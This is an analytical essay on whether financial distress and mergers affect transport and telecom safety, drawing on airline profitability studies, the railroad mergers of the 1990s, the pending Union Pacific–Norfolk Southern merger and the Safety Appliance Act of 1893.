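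There are also reasons to expect money trouble to have no effect on safety. Insurers can raise premiums for a careless airline, and pilots and cabin crew have their own lives to protect. Failing airlines in the United States also tended to merge instead of closing, and Rose notes that accidents make an airline worth less to a buyer. Many owners hope to sell during a shakeout, which gives them a reason to protect their airline's safety record.

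Savage (1998), in *The Economics of Railroad Safety*, considers the same objection for railroads, where worn-out track and unpaid injury claims should lower the sale price. He concludes that the prospect of a lower price did not restrain the managers and shareholders of several railroads in the 1960s.

### Railroads in the 1960s

Many American railroads were so short of money in the 1960s that they put off track maintenance. Track takes years to deteriorate and customers cannot easily check it, so the effects were slow to appear, but derailments and worker injuries eventually rose. Savage thinks the discovery of this neglect, together with public concern, was probably a major reason for the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, which let the government regulate every area of railroad safety.

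In 1983, the economist Devra Golbe compared collisions and derailments per ton-mile (one ton moved one mile) with net income per ton-mile at 90 of the larger railroads between 1963 and 1967. The loss-making railroads had accident rates two-thirds higher than the profitable ones. Among the loss-makers, larger losses went with more accidents.

This is a large effect, but the study compared different railroads over a short period, and something other than money may explain part of the gap. A railroad with many lightly used lines runs more trains for each ton it moves, which raises its accidents per ton-mile, and it also struggles to make a profit. Accidents also cost money, so they may have caused some of the losses.

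### Airline profits and accidents

The early airline studies did not find that airlines in financial trouble were less safe. In 1986 Golbe compared 11 of the large established airlines over 1963–66 and again over 1967–70. Rose reports in her 1991 review that the more profitable ones tended to have more accidents, but that the relation was not statistically significant.

In her 1987 paper, Rose found no sign in industry-wide data for 1956 to 1984 that accidents rose after unprofitable years. She also collected figures for individual airlines. In her basic model, which covered 26 of them, a ten-percentage-point higher operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax) was associated with about 3% fewer accidents, but the standard error was almost as large as the effect.

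Oddly, in five of six periods in the same data, airlines that spent less on maintenance per mile had only a half to two-thirds of the accident rate of those that spent more. Rose suspected that the big spenders included the international airlines, which had more accidents for other reasons, and perhaps airlines with older aircraft. Maintenance spending is therefore a poor measure of how careful an airline is.

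Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used more airlines and a better method. She followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, which gave her 726 yearly records. Accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, so she described them with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events. An airline with D departures in a year expects

D × exp(a + b × m + other factors)

accidents, where m is its operating margin in the previous year. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's past experience, its share of international flights, whether it was an Alaskan carrier, and the calendar year.

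Across all the airlines, she estimated b at −0.97. A margin 7.6 points higher, one standard deviation in her sample, was therefore associated with 7.4% fewer accidents in the following year. The standard error was 0.54, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The estimate was larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That comparison removes lasting differences in management, which could make some airlines both more profitable and safer without one causing the other.

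Small and large airlines differ in ways the average doesn't show. The table uses Rose's estimates to show how accidents change after an airline's margin falls by ten points. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the estimates that compare each airline with itself.

| Airlines | Departures a year | Comparing all airlines | Comparing each airline with itself | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
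| Small (15) | Under 75,000 | +26% | +32% | +10% to +59% |
| Medium (14) | 75,000 to 225,000 | +9% | +20% | +6% to +36% |
| Large (6) | Over 225,000 | 0% | +7% | −4% to +20% |

The intervals overlap, and in the accident data Rose could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. The results also provide little evidence about very large airlines close to failure, because all six were still flying in 1986, when her data end.

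She found a clearer difference in incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Among 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, a margin one point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2% to 3% fewer at medium ones. At large airlines, higher margins went with more reported incidents. These figures are less reliable than accident counts because airlines can fail to report incidents. But if struggling small airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true effect would be larger.

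### What a bad year does to a small airline

The average rate in Rose's sample for 1981 to 1986 was 3.42 accidents per million departures. At that rate, a small airline making 50,000 flights a year would have about one accident every six years on average.

Now suppose its operating margin falls by ten points, from a profit of 5% to a loss of 5%. Rose's estimates of b for small airlines run from about −2.04 to −2.78. The accident rate is therefore multiplied by between exp(2.04 × 0.10) = 1.23 and exp(2.78 × 0.10) = 1.32, so the airline would expect between 0.210 and 0.226 accidents in the following year. If its margin stayed that low, it would have one extra accident every 18 to 26 years. Most would kill nobody, since only about one accident in eight in the sample was fatal.

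This change is tiny for a passenger choosing a flight, but it matters more to a regulator facing a shakeout. If twenty such airlines began losing money at the same time, they would have about one extra accident a year between them. The accident rate in Rose's sample was falling by about 7% a year for other reasons, so a ten-point fall in margin would cancel three or four years of that improvement for a small airline.

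### Airlines that almost meet their targets

Peter Madsen, a management scholar at Brigham Young University, found instead that accident risk was highest at airlines that came very close to their profit targets, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident was 7% less likely. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

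Madsen started from the behavioural theory of the firm, according to *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) in the university's newspaper, The Daily Universe. In this theory, managers judge results against a target instead of trying to earn as much as possible. An airline just short of its target may still reach it by putting off a repair, while one far short cannot. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it, and he does not think managers decide to cut safety to hit a number.

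A peak in the middle could also explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. A researcher who fits a straight line to the data will find that more profitable airlines are safer if most airlines in the sample are above their targets, and less safe if most are below.

Madsen's findings are better evidence about pressure on managers than about insolvency, so they need not contradict the idea that nearly bankrupt airlines are the most dangerous. He compared each airline's financial results with a target based on its own recent past. An airline that had made losses equal to 5% of its revenue every year for several years would be close to its target, even if it was about to run out of money. An airline far below its target might be a rich one that had a bad year.

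### Fuel prices, interest rates and market concentration

Stamolampros compared airline accidents with financial pressures on the whole industry, including the price of jet fuel, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility, rather than with each airline's profits. He counted the accidents and serious incidents of the larger US airlines in each month from June 1990 to December 2014, a total of 1,628, excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001. An airline's crash does not change the price of oil, so this design largely avoids the problem that accidents themselves reduce profits.

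A 10% rise in the price of fuel was associated with 8% to 9% more accidents three months later. The typical month had five accidents, so this is about one more every two months. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2% to 14% for the increase. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more accidents, while industrial output made no significant difference. The fuel result is fragile because it was significant only with a three-month delay. The interest rate and stock market results held up with different delays.

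He also tried to find out whether the extra accidents came from managers' decisions or from stress among employees. He measured managers' decisions by the number of workplace safety violations per government inspection, and stress by 2,718 reviews that airline staff posted on the website Glassdoor. Violations went up after fuel prices and interest rates rose, and the increase explained by these costs was associated with more accidents. Employee satisfaction had no significant effect, so he attributes the extra accidents to managers' decisions.

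However, he had 286 months of data for the violations but only 80 for the reviews, which makes an effect of financial stress harder to detect in the reviews. Workplace violations also concern staff safety, and an airline might neglect the safety of its baggage handlers while still maintaining its engines properly.

The study is also one of the few to test directly how market concentration affects safety. Accidents were somewhat less common when concentration rose, which favours the view that consolidation helps safety, but the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. It is based on month-to-month changes, so it would miss any effect of a merger that took years to appear.

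### Why the studies disagree

Accidents are so rare that a small study will often miss a real effect. For the small airline in the example above, the rise from 0.171 to 0.210 accidents a year would take about 450 years of flying to stand out clearly from chance, even if researchers knew its normal rate exactly. Rose had data on 15 small airlines over 30 years, but not on every airline for the whole period, so she had fewer than 450 airline-years. The higher accident rates of the 1950s and 1960s made an effect easier to detect. Golbe had a much smaller chance of finding one because she studied only 11 airlines over a few years, and all were large established carriers, the group in which Rose later found the weakest effect.

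Industry-wide data can also hide trouble at small airlines, because the six largest made a large share of all flights and had steady records. Rose's industry-wide study had only 29 observations, one a year, while Stamolampros's had nearly 300, one a month.

Accidents can also cause money trouble, since an airline that crashes must repair or replace aircraft and may lose passengers. This could make money trouble look more dangerous than it is, so Rose used the previous year's profit. Skipping maintenance creates the opposite bias. It raises profit straight away, so some airlines will look financially healthy because they skip it, which would make the link between low profits and accidents look weaker than it is. Rose's method does not fully remove this bias.

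Closer inspection can also hide the effect of money trouble on safety. The FAA already treated an airline's finances as a reason for closer inspection, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988). If inspectors watch financially weak airlines more closely and make them fix faults, those airlines will have fewer accidents than they otherwise would, so a study could find no link between finances and accidents.

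Records of violations can make an operator look less safe than it is, because officials find more faults where they look harder. In the 1980s the FAA fined Eastern, one of Rose's six large airlines, a record $9.5 million. Eastern said that many of the violations were trivial paperwork, and the head of the FAA replied that record-keeping was small but important. Rose pointed out that the large fines of that time might mean that airlines were careless, or only that the agency wanted to look serious.

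Overall, the evidence suggests that money trouble makes small and medium airlines modestly less safe. Rose's result held when she compared each airline with itself over time, and a study of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 by the economist William Evans produced nearly identical but less precise estimates. For large airlines the effect is uncertain and may be zero. If so, consolidation would make flying safer mainly by removing small airlines in trouble, because making a large airline richer would do little for safety.

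### Where inspectors should look

GAO reviewed the research in 1988 for members of Congress who wanted to publish safety comparisons for travellers. It found that the studies were evenly split on whether finances affected safety, and there were too few accidents to show significant differences between similar airlines. It therefore advised against using financial data to rank airlines, but thought the data could help the FAA decide which ones to inspect first.

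GAO listed financial trouble among several "risk precursors", signs that an airline was more likely to break safety rules. Others were rapid growth, heavy use of outside contractors for maintenance or training, and weak internal audits. ValuJet had grown fast and relied heavily on contractors before its 1996 crash.

The later studies support different ways of targeting inspections. Rose's results suggest focusing on smaller airlines whose margins have just fallen, while Madsen suggested that regulators concentrate on airlines close to their profit targets. Stamolampros proposed more checks across the whole industry when fuel prices rise or markets become unsettled. He also proposed that regulators and airlines consider a minimum level of fuel hedging (fixing part of the cost of fuel in advance), so that a price rise would put less pressure on safety budgets.

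Of these, Rose's advice is the most useful in a shakeout, because the weakest firms are easy to identify and the extra risk seems to be greatest among them. It would also cost little, since the FAA would only have to move inspectors it already employs. But regulators may lack the financial data they need. In 1988 the government did not require most commuter airlines, the smallest scheduled carriers, to submit any. Rose had to leave them out of her study for lack of data, although she thought they might be even more sensitive to financial pressure than the small jet airlines.

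## Do mergers themselves create danger?

During a shakeout, stronger companies often buy the struggling operators that Rose's results suggest inspectors should watch. A purchase removes an owner with reason to skimp on safety, but two workforces with different rules, computers and habits then have to run one network. A merged company may therefore be safer than its parts in the long run but more dangerous for its first few years.

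Suppose a merger eventually lowers the accident rate by a share g but raises it by a share h during the t years it takes to combine the companies. The transition adds h × t years' worth of accidents at the old rate, and the merged company then needs h × t/g years to make up for them. If accidents rise 30% for two years and then settle 5% below the old rate, that takes 12 years. Ellig and McLaughlin found no consistent long-run gain across 16 railroad mergers, so railroad mergers may offer little to offset the accidents added during a bad transition.

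### Union Pacific and Southern Pacific

Union Pacific took control of Southern Pacific, a weaker competitor, in September 1996. It cut at least 1,500 jobs while traffic was growing, and it had too few tracks, yards and locomotives for the extra trains. By the summer of 1997 trains were backing up in Texas. At the end of October the Surface Transportation Board (STB), the federal agency that approves railroad mergers, issued an emergency order that opened some of the Houston traffic to a competitor.

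On 22 June 1997 two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Devine, Texas, killing two crew members and two people who may have been riding on one of the trains. A collision in Kansas in July killed an engineer, and another at Fort Worth in August killed two more crew members. The NTSB concluded that the Devine dispatcher had given a crew the wrong instructions about which track it could use, and had missed the mistake when the crew read them back. It also blamed the company's managers for having no policy on how much work a dispatcher could safely handle.

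The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, then surveyed the merged company. *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998), by the FRA and the STB, reports that inspectors found Union Pacific had paid experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave, then let its own crews run trains on territory whose operating rules they had not learned. Dispatchers lacked training, the two companies' databases were incompatible, and the railroad had not carried out drug and alcohol tests as its own programme required. The FRA blamed managers who had concentrated on saving labour and meeting productivity goals.

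Inspectors found similar problems after Burlington Northern and the Santa Fe merged to form BNSF in 1995. Managers told staff to identify each train by "BNSF" and its locomotive's number, but the two old fleets shared some numbers, so two trains could have the same name on the radio. Each half of the company also kept its own operating rules, which confused crews and dispatchers who worked on the other half's lines.

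Some of the FRA's evidence is weaker than it looks. In February 1996 a BNSF freight train derailed on the Cajon Pass in California, killing two of its crew. Field managers knew that the radio devices engineers used to apply the brakes from the rear of a train were unreliable, but nobody had told headquarters. The FRA attributed the accident to this failure to communicate after the merger. But it also wrote that Burlington Northern's practices before the merger had not ensured that crews used the devices correctly, so the merger may only have failed to fix an existing problem.

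The agency's third example was Wisconsin Central, a regional railroad that bought a smaller neighbour, Fox Valley & Western, in 1995. Many of the neighbour's workers had left, so managers repaired track and drove trains when they should have been supervising. The FRA described the accident rate as "static" over the next year, but by its own figures the rate fell 24%, from 13.79 to 10.54 accidents per million train-miles.

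The Union Pacific case is the strongest evidence that mergers create danger, though it is only one merger. The job cuts, the congestion and the fatal collisions came close together, and the inspectors could describe how one led to another.

### What merging railroads have to file

In March 2002, the FRA and the STB adopted a final rule that imposes a safety mandate only on companies that want to combine. According to Progressive Railroading's *FRA issues final rule addressing safe operations after future mergers* (2002), officials believed that the mergers of the 1990s had produced systemic safety deficiencies.

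A Class I railroad, the largest category, must prepare a safety integration plan if it wants to merge with another Class I railroad or combine operations with a medium-sized one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002), it must file the plan with the FRA within 60 days after applying to the STB. The plan covers twelve subjects, from track and signals to hazardous materials. For each one, the company must explain how the railroads differ, how the merged railroad will work, what steps it will take, how much money and staff it will commit, and when it will finish.

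One of the twelve subjects is corporate culture, which the rule defines as all the commitments, directives and practices by which managers and employees run a railroad. The companies must describe how their cultures lead to different ways of working and how they will adopt one set of best practices. Several other requirements correspond closely to the failures of the 1990s.

| What inspectors found | What the companies must now set out |
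|---|---|
| Union Pacific cut at least 1,500 jobs as traffic grew | Current and proposed staff numbers in each job the merger affects |
| Its crews worked on territory whose rules they had not learned | Courses and tests for employees who move to new territory or get new rules |
| Its dispatchers lacked training | Dispatcher training, and the criteria for setting workloads |
| Both merged railroads had incompatible databases | How they will exchange data on train contents, movements and hazardous cargo |
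| BNSF kept two sets of operating rules | How they will reconcile the differences |

The FRA approves a plan if it gives a reasonable assurance of safety at every step. It also reports its findings to the STB's environmental staff, and the STB decides whether the merger can go ahead. The merged railroad must then follow the plan until it finishes combining the two networks, and each day of a violation counts as a separate offence. The railroad may amend the plan as problems arise. An amendment takes effect after 30 days unless the FRA rejects it, so a weak one could take effect because the agency was too busy to review it in time.

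The rule sets no minimum number of dispatchers and no maximum workload. Companies propose their own figures, and the FRA judges them using information that comes largely from the companies. The same kind of dependence also weakened the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

Unlike the final rule, the 1998 proposal would have covered Amtrak (the national passenger railroad), commuter lines, the larger new railroads, and some mergers between medium-sized railroads. The final rule would not cover a purchase like Wisconsin Central's, although the FRA had used that purchase to argue that smaller railroads have the same difficulties.

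Regulators had already tried this when Norfolk Southern and CSX agreed to buy Conrail, the main freight railroad of the Northeast, and divide it between them. The FRA assessed the safety of the division and recommended that the STB require a plan from each buyer. The STB agreed, and each company filed a plan describing every stage of its part of the integration. The FRA then checked the companies' progress and reported it to the STB.

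The buyers began running their shares of Conrail in June 1999, and despite plans for safe integration, both had serious congestion and delays that summer. Delays at Union Pacific had made work less safe by overloading crews and supervisors, so a regulator cannot treat congestion as a purely commercial problem.

### The proposed coast-to-coast railroad

The largest test of the rule so far is the pending $85 billion merger that Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern announced in July 2025. Daily Voice's *Senators, AGs Oppose Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Merger* (2026) reports that the combined railroad would cover more than 50,000 miles in 43 states and carry about 40% of American rail freight.

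The STB rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in May, suspended the case until the companies supplied more information, and resumed the review on 18 August, according to its *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026). In September it unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the application without a review, according to Union Pacific (2026).

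As of early December 2026, the STB has not ruled on the merits. Comments were due on 18 November, and responses to them are due on 16 February 2027. Franz (2026), in the magazine Railfan & Railroad, expects a decision in late summer 2027 at the earliest. Before ruling, the STB must also complete an environmental impact statement, and that review takes into account the FRA's findings on the safety plan.

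Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern filed their revised *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) on 30 April. They propose to combine operations over three years, and to keep each railroad's existing safety programmes until they have reviewed them and worked out how to join them. They expect no harm to safety, mainly because the two networks meet end to end, at cities such as Chicago and Memphis. They therefore anticipate fewer problems than in a merger that aims to eliminate overlapping lines.

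That argument applies to only part of what happened in the 1990s. Railroads that don't overlap have fewer duplicate yards to close and less reason to cut yard staff. But incompatible databases, unfamiliar rules and two locomotives with the same name can cause problems whenever two railroads combine their systems, even if their tracks don't overlap.

Unions disagree about the merger. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants the STB to reject it. BLET's president, Mark Wallace, said that "the very act of merging two railroad cultures creates safety risks". The signalmen's union, quoted in Trains' *Signalmen's union becomes latest to oppose UP-NS merger* (2025), warned that having fewer skilled workers cover larger territories would make failures more likely and repairs slower. Union Pacific has promised current employees lifetime job protection, but that does not commit the company to replacing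 those who retire.

SMART-TD, which represents conductors, at first said Union Pacific led the industry in accidents, injuries and deaths. The companies say in their plan that Union Pacific had the second-lowest rate of personal injuries among the large railroads in 2024. Both claims could be true if the union meant totals rather than rates, because Union Pacific is one of the biggest railroads. The union endorsed the merger after negotiating employment protections, so the endorsement is weak evidence that its safety concerns had been met.

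Other objections concern towns and passengers. Mathews (2026), in *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments*, reviewed the November filings for the Rail Passengers Association, which opposes the merger as proposed. The National League of Cities found that the companies' operating plan included a 14,533-foot train on a stretch of line where their environmental data gave a maximum of 7,785 feet. Longer trains block road crossings for longer, which can delay ambulances. Amtrak, which takes no position on the merger, commissioned a study that estimated one stretch in Mississippi would run at 117% of its capacity under the companies' traffic plan. If that estimate is right, the merged railroad could repeat the congestion of 1997.

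The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia also asked the STB to reject the merger, and eight senators sent a similar letter. These are the opponents with the most political weight, and as Daily Voice reports them, their objections are mostly about prices, service and competition, although safety is formally part of the review.

### One software fault in seven states

A merger can also leave many customers dependent on one system, so a single fault can cut them all off at once. This danger can last long after the companies have finished combining.

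Late on 9 April 2014, Pacific time, software in Englewood, Colorado, stopped routing calls to 911, the American emergency number. It belonged to Intrado, a contractor that handled emergency calls for several telephone companies. The software gave each call an identifying code and stopped routing new calls when it reached a built-in limit on the number of codes. Calls did not switch automatically to Intrado's second centre in Miami, and staff were slow to recognise the problem because the system had classed its alarms as minor.

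The outage lasted up to six hours. The FCC found that more than 6,600 calls in seven states had failed to reach an emergency call centre, and that Washington had lost the service across the whole state. In 2015 CenturyLink settled with the commission for $16 million, Verizon for $3.4 million, and Intrado, the contractor whose software had failed, for $1.4 million. Hiring a contractor did not relieve the telephone companies of their duty to get their customers' calls through.

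Concentration does not necessarily make more calls fail on average. If contractors handle equal shares of calls and each is out of order for the same fraction of the time, callers lose that fraction of their calls whether there is one contractor or ten. With one contractor, though, everyone loses the service at once, and neighbouring areas cannot help. If two independent contractors were each out for six hours a year and could take over each other's calls, both would be out together for about 15 seconds a year on average.

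That result depends on the centres failing independently. Two centres that run the same faulty software can fail together, and a working backup is useless if calls don't reach it, as in Miami. One large company could be safer than several small ones if it kept two different systems and tested the switch between them. Several telephone companies had hired the same contractor, so the number of telephone companies did not show how concentrated the emergency service had become. Mergers between them did not cause the fault, and the case is better evidence about the danger of a shared system than about the effects of a shakeout.

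### Could the international review have found a bad transition?

The broadest evidence on railway reorganisation is more reassuring. *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Andrew Evans of Imperial College London wrote for the OECD's International Transport Forum, found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety.

Evans considered Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan, Great Britain and the 25 countries then in the European Union, but only the United States, Japan and Great Britain had accident records long and consistent enough to test. He studied privatisation, the loosening of economic controls, the separation of track from trains, and the opening of lines to new operators. He did not study mergers, and several of these changes increased the number of companies. The dangers he lists, such as inexperienced newcomers and duties that fall between two organisations,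 come mostly from splitting railways up.

For Britain and Japan he fitted a trend to the accident rate before privatisation and compared later accidents with its projection. British Rail, the state operator, had cut the rate of fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns by about 5% a year. Continuing that trend would have meant 10.8 such accidents in Britain between 1994 and 2003, and there were 9. The 9 accidents killed 59 people, against an expected 39.6, mainly because 31 died in one collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. In Japan, accidents after the 1987 privatisation were slightly rarer than the trend predicted, but the difference was not significant.

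This method could easily miss a short rise in the risk of rare accidents. The difference between the 9 fatal accidents in Britain and the 10.8 expected had a standard error of 5.0. If the risk of a fatal collision had doubled for the first two years after privatisation, Britain would have had only two or three extra accidents, well within the range of chance. Evans also grouped these accidents into periods of about five years, which would have made a brief rise even harder to detect.

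More common fatal accidents, such as a train striking one person, give better evidence because they happened often enough to plot every year. Their rate was below the pre-privatisation trend in each of the nine years after privatisation, and a large temporary rise would have been visible. The British figures are therefore good evidence against a general collapse in safety, but they are poor evidence about the kind of collision that killed people on Union Pacific in 1997.

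The American studies in the review cannot settle the matter either. Clarke and Loeb's data end in 1992, four years before Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific. Savage's data run to 2002, but he was testing the laws of the 1970s and 1980 and did not isolate the years after each merger. Evans's review also includes a finding that bears more directly on job cuts. A team that searched for studies of privatisation and health found one strong result, that stress-related illness rose among employees after a privatisation in which the company had cut staff.

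Evans's result may also reflect what governments did to prepare. Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff throughout the 1980s. It had grown to about 70 by the end of March 1994, partly because officials expected privatisation to make its work harder and partly in response to earlier accidents. Evans thought such preparation might have prevented a deterioration in safety, but the data were not detailed enough to show whether it had.

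## Does a crash speed up or delay safety rules?

A financial crash could either speed up or delay safety rules. People who have lost money may turn against an industry they used to admire, which makes it easier to regulate. But companies short of cash can say, sometimes truthfully, that they cannot afford new equipment. Governments also cannot prepare for a crash in the same way that Britain prepared for railway privatisation, when it could double its inspectorate beforehand because it had chosen the date.

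### What crashes do to financial law

The effect of crashes on financial law is better understood. Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* covers three centuries of share trading in England and the United States and finds that most of the major new rules came right after a crash. All the securities regulation Parliament enacted or considered in the eighteenth century followed a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American law in 1792, the year of a big crash, and the federal Acts of the early 1930s followed the crash of 1929. The telegraph and the telephone changed how people traded shares, but neither led to a burst of new regulation.

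Banner argues that the public is always somewhat suspicious of speculators. While prices are rising, too many people are making money for restrictions to have much chance of passing. When prices fall, many of the market's defenders become critics. He calls this a general trend, and admits that not every crash led to a law and that some laws passed when there had been no crash.

*Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, later tested a similar idea using a timeline of 26 countries over 200 years. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking on two centuries of scandals, scandals tend to come before new rules.

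It is harder to see why the same process would produce safety rules. A fall in share prices changes what shareholders want, but it gives brakemen and passengers no new evidence of danger. If Banner's explanation applies only to investors, financial laws should follow soon after each crash, while safety mandates should come at irregular intervals, when other events prompt them. The table counts calendar years from the start of each crash.

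| Core episode | Crash began | First new financial law | Next major safety mandate | What prompted the mandate | Years to financial law / safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1845 | 1846, on winding up failed railway schemes | 1889, signalling and brakes | Armagh collision | 1 / 44 |
| US railroads | 1893 | From 1911, state laws on share sales | 1903, wider rules on brakes and couplers | Loopholes in the Act of 1893 | 18 / 10 |
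| US wireless | 1910 | From 1911, state laws on share sales | 1912, constant watch on ships' radios | *Prinz Joachim* and *Titanic* | 1 / 2 |
| US aviation | 1929 | 1933, Securities Act | 1938, Civil Aeronautics Act | Air crashes, and airlines seeking protection | 4 / 9 |
| US telecoms | 2000 | 2002, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 2004, wider reporting of network outages | Fear of terrorism after September 2001 | 2 / 4 |

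The safety mandates fit the prediction. They came between 2 and 44 years after the crash, and none was a response to a fall in share prices.

The financial laws fit the pattern less well. Only the aviation and telecoms crashes clearly led to a law protecting investors, and the one that followed the aviation crash, the Securities Act of 1933, had little to do with aircraft shares in particular. Britain's law of 1846 helped subscribers wind up railway schemes that would never be built, but Parliament did not prescribe a standard form of accounts until 1868, after the next crash. The 1868 Act also required some trains to give passengers a way to alert the guard, a minor safety mandate compared with the law of 1889.

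The American state laws also support the theory only weakly. States passed most of these "blue-sky laws" between 1911 and 1931, according to the Cato Institute's *Wasting a Crisis*. The first passed as the United Wireless case ended, but the laws covered shares in general, so the timing may be a coincidence. Railroad investors had waited 18 years for this limited protection.

### Couplers, brakes and the panic of 1893

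The American railroads are a closer test because Congress passed a major safety mandate just before the crash, and the railroads had to comply with it during a depression.

Freight cars at the time mostly had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a slot and dropped a pin through it. Other brakemen walked along the roofs of moving trains to turn each car's brake by hand. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

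An automatic coupler locks when two cars meet, and a worker can release it without stepping between them. In the automatic air brake, compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. When the engineer lets air out, the pressure drop opens a valve on each car, and air from the car's own tank pushes the brakes on. The brakes also come on if the train breaks apart, because the break opens the pipe.

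Passenger trains had switched to air brakes by about 1877. In 1889, however, less than 8% of freight cars had automatic ones (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*). Freight cars travelled in mixed trains over many companies' lines, so a company gained little from fitting brakes to its own cars until others did the same. The early air brake also worked badly on long freight trains because the rear cars braked later than the front ones, a problem that its inventor, George Westinghouse, largely solved in 1887.

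State laws on the equipment conflicted, and McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done. Opponents still objected to the cost, which they put at $75 a car, or $75 million in all. The House approved the final bill by 181 to 85. President Benjamin Harrison, who had recommended the measure to Congress three times, signed it on 2 March 1893, two days before he left office.

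The Philadelphia & Reading had failed ten days earlier, and the general panic began in May. If the bill had been delayed by a few weeks, a new Congress would have considered it while railroads were failing one after another. Democrats, who had cast most of the votes against it, would have controlled both chambers. It might still have passed, because both parties had endorsed the idea in 1892, but the objection about cost would have been much stronger.

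*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, gave the railroads until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to every car in interstate traffic and power brakes to enough cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. A railroad that had fitted enough brakes could refuse other companies' cars if they lacked them, so early adopters could put pressure on the rest. But the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could extend the deadline "for good cause" after a hearing.

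### Two extensions and the deaths in between

The panic gave the railroads an argument for delay. In June 1896, 151 of them were still in receivership. *Safety Appliances on Cars*, an 1897 newspaper article, reported that many cars needed rebuilding just to bring their couplers to the standard height, and that many railroads had asked or would ask for more time. Usselman found that many railroads blamed the depression of the mid-1890s for their failure to buy air brakes.

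On 23 December 1897, nine days before the deadline, the ICC gave two more years to the railroads that had applied and required them to report on their equipment every six months. This is listed as *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* in the Monthly Catalog, an official list of government publications. Two years later, the railroads asked for another year, citing delays and expense at a hearing reported in *Ask Still Further Time*. E. E. Clark, president of the conductors' union, replied that it was hard to balance dollars against lives, and that nobody could compel the railroads to keep their new couplers in repair until the law took effect. *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* records that the ICC allowed seven months, and the full requirements applied from 1 August 1900.

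The ICC's statistical years ended in June, so its figures for 1901 cover almost exactly the first year after the deadline. The rates in the table come from McDonald's counts of coupling and uncoupling accidents.

| Year to June | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 49 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 35 |
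| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11 |
| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 14 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11 |

Deaths fell most in the first year of the depression, before any railroad had to comply. Railroads had less freight to move and employed 11% fewer trainmen, so the slump probably prevented many accidents. Some companies had also been fitting the new equipment since after 1888, partly because it made trains cheaper to run, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

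The injury rate fell by more than 40% between 1900 and 1901, while the railroads were hiring, which is better evidence that the law worked. Britain offers a rough comparison because Parliament left couplings out of its 1889 Act. By Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths among American trainmen fell from 1.73 per thousand in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901, while the British rate fell only from 0.94 to 0.74.

If every railroad had met the original deadline, and accident rates had dropped at once to the level of 1901, about 100 fewer trainmen would have died and 6,300 fewer would have been injured over the 31 months of extensions. The delay probably caused fewer deaths and injuries than this, because some companies would have missed the original deadline anyway.

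Work on the trains became deadlier overall during the recovery. The death rate for American trainmen from all causes fell from 8.52 per thousand in 1889 to 6.45 in 1895, then rose to 7.35 in 1901. Deaths from coupling and braking continued to fall, so other dangers must have grown, probably because the lines were busier.

The crash can explain only part of the delay. By the end of 1899, when the ICC granted the second extension, most of the failed companies had finished reorganising, but the railroads still said they needed more time. More recently, without any general collapse in the industry, they won a longer delay for positive train control, which can brake a speeding train remotely. The original deadline was the end of 2015. According to ISHN's *Railroads get delay on safety system*, no freight railroad expected to meet it, and the industry lobbied for more time, citing budget shortfalls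 and technical problems. The new deadline was the end of 2018, with possible extensions to 2020. Railroads will probably ask for more time whenever a mandate is expensive, and a crash makes the request harder to refuse.

### Did the mergers help railroads comply?

Most railroads fitted the new equipment before the mergers were complete. It was widespread by 1900, when the seven groups that would control two-thirds of the mileage by 1906 were still forming. Reorganisation may have helped more than merger, because it made creditors of the failed companies give up some of what they were owed. Daggett reports that gross railroad earnings then rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906, and that strong companies spent enormous sums on improvements.

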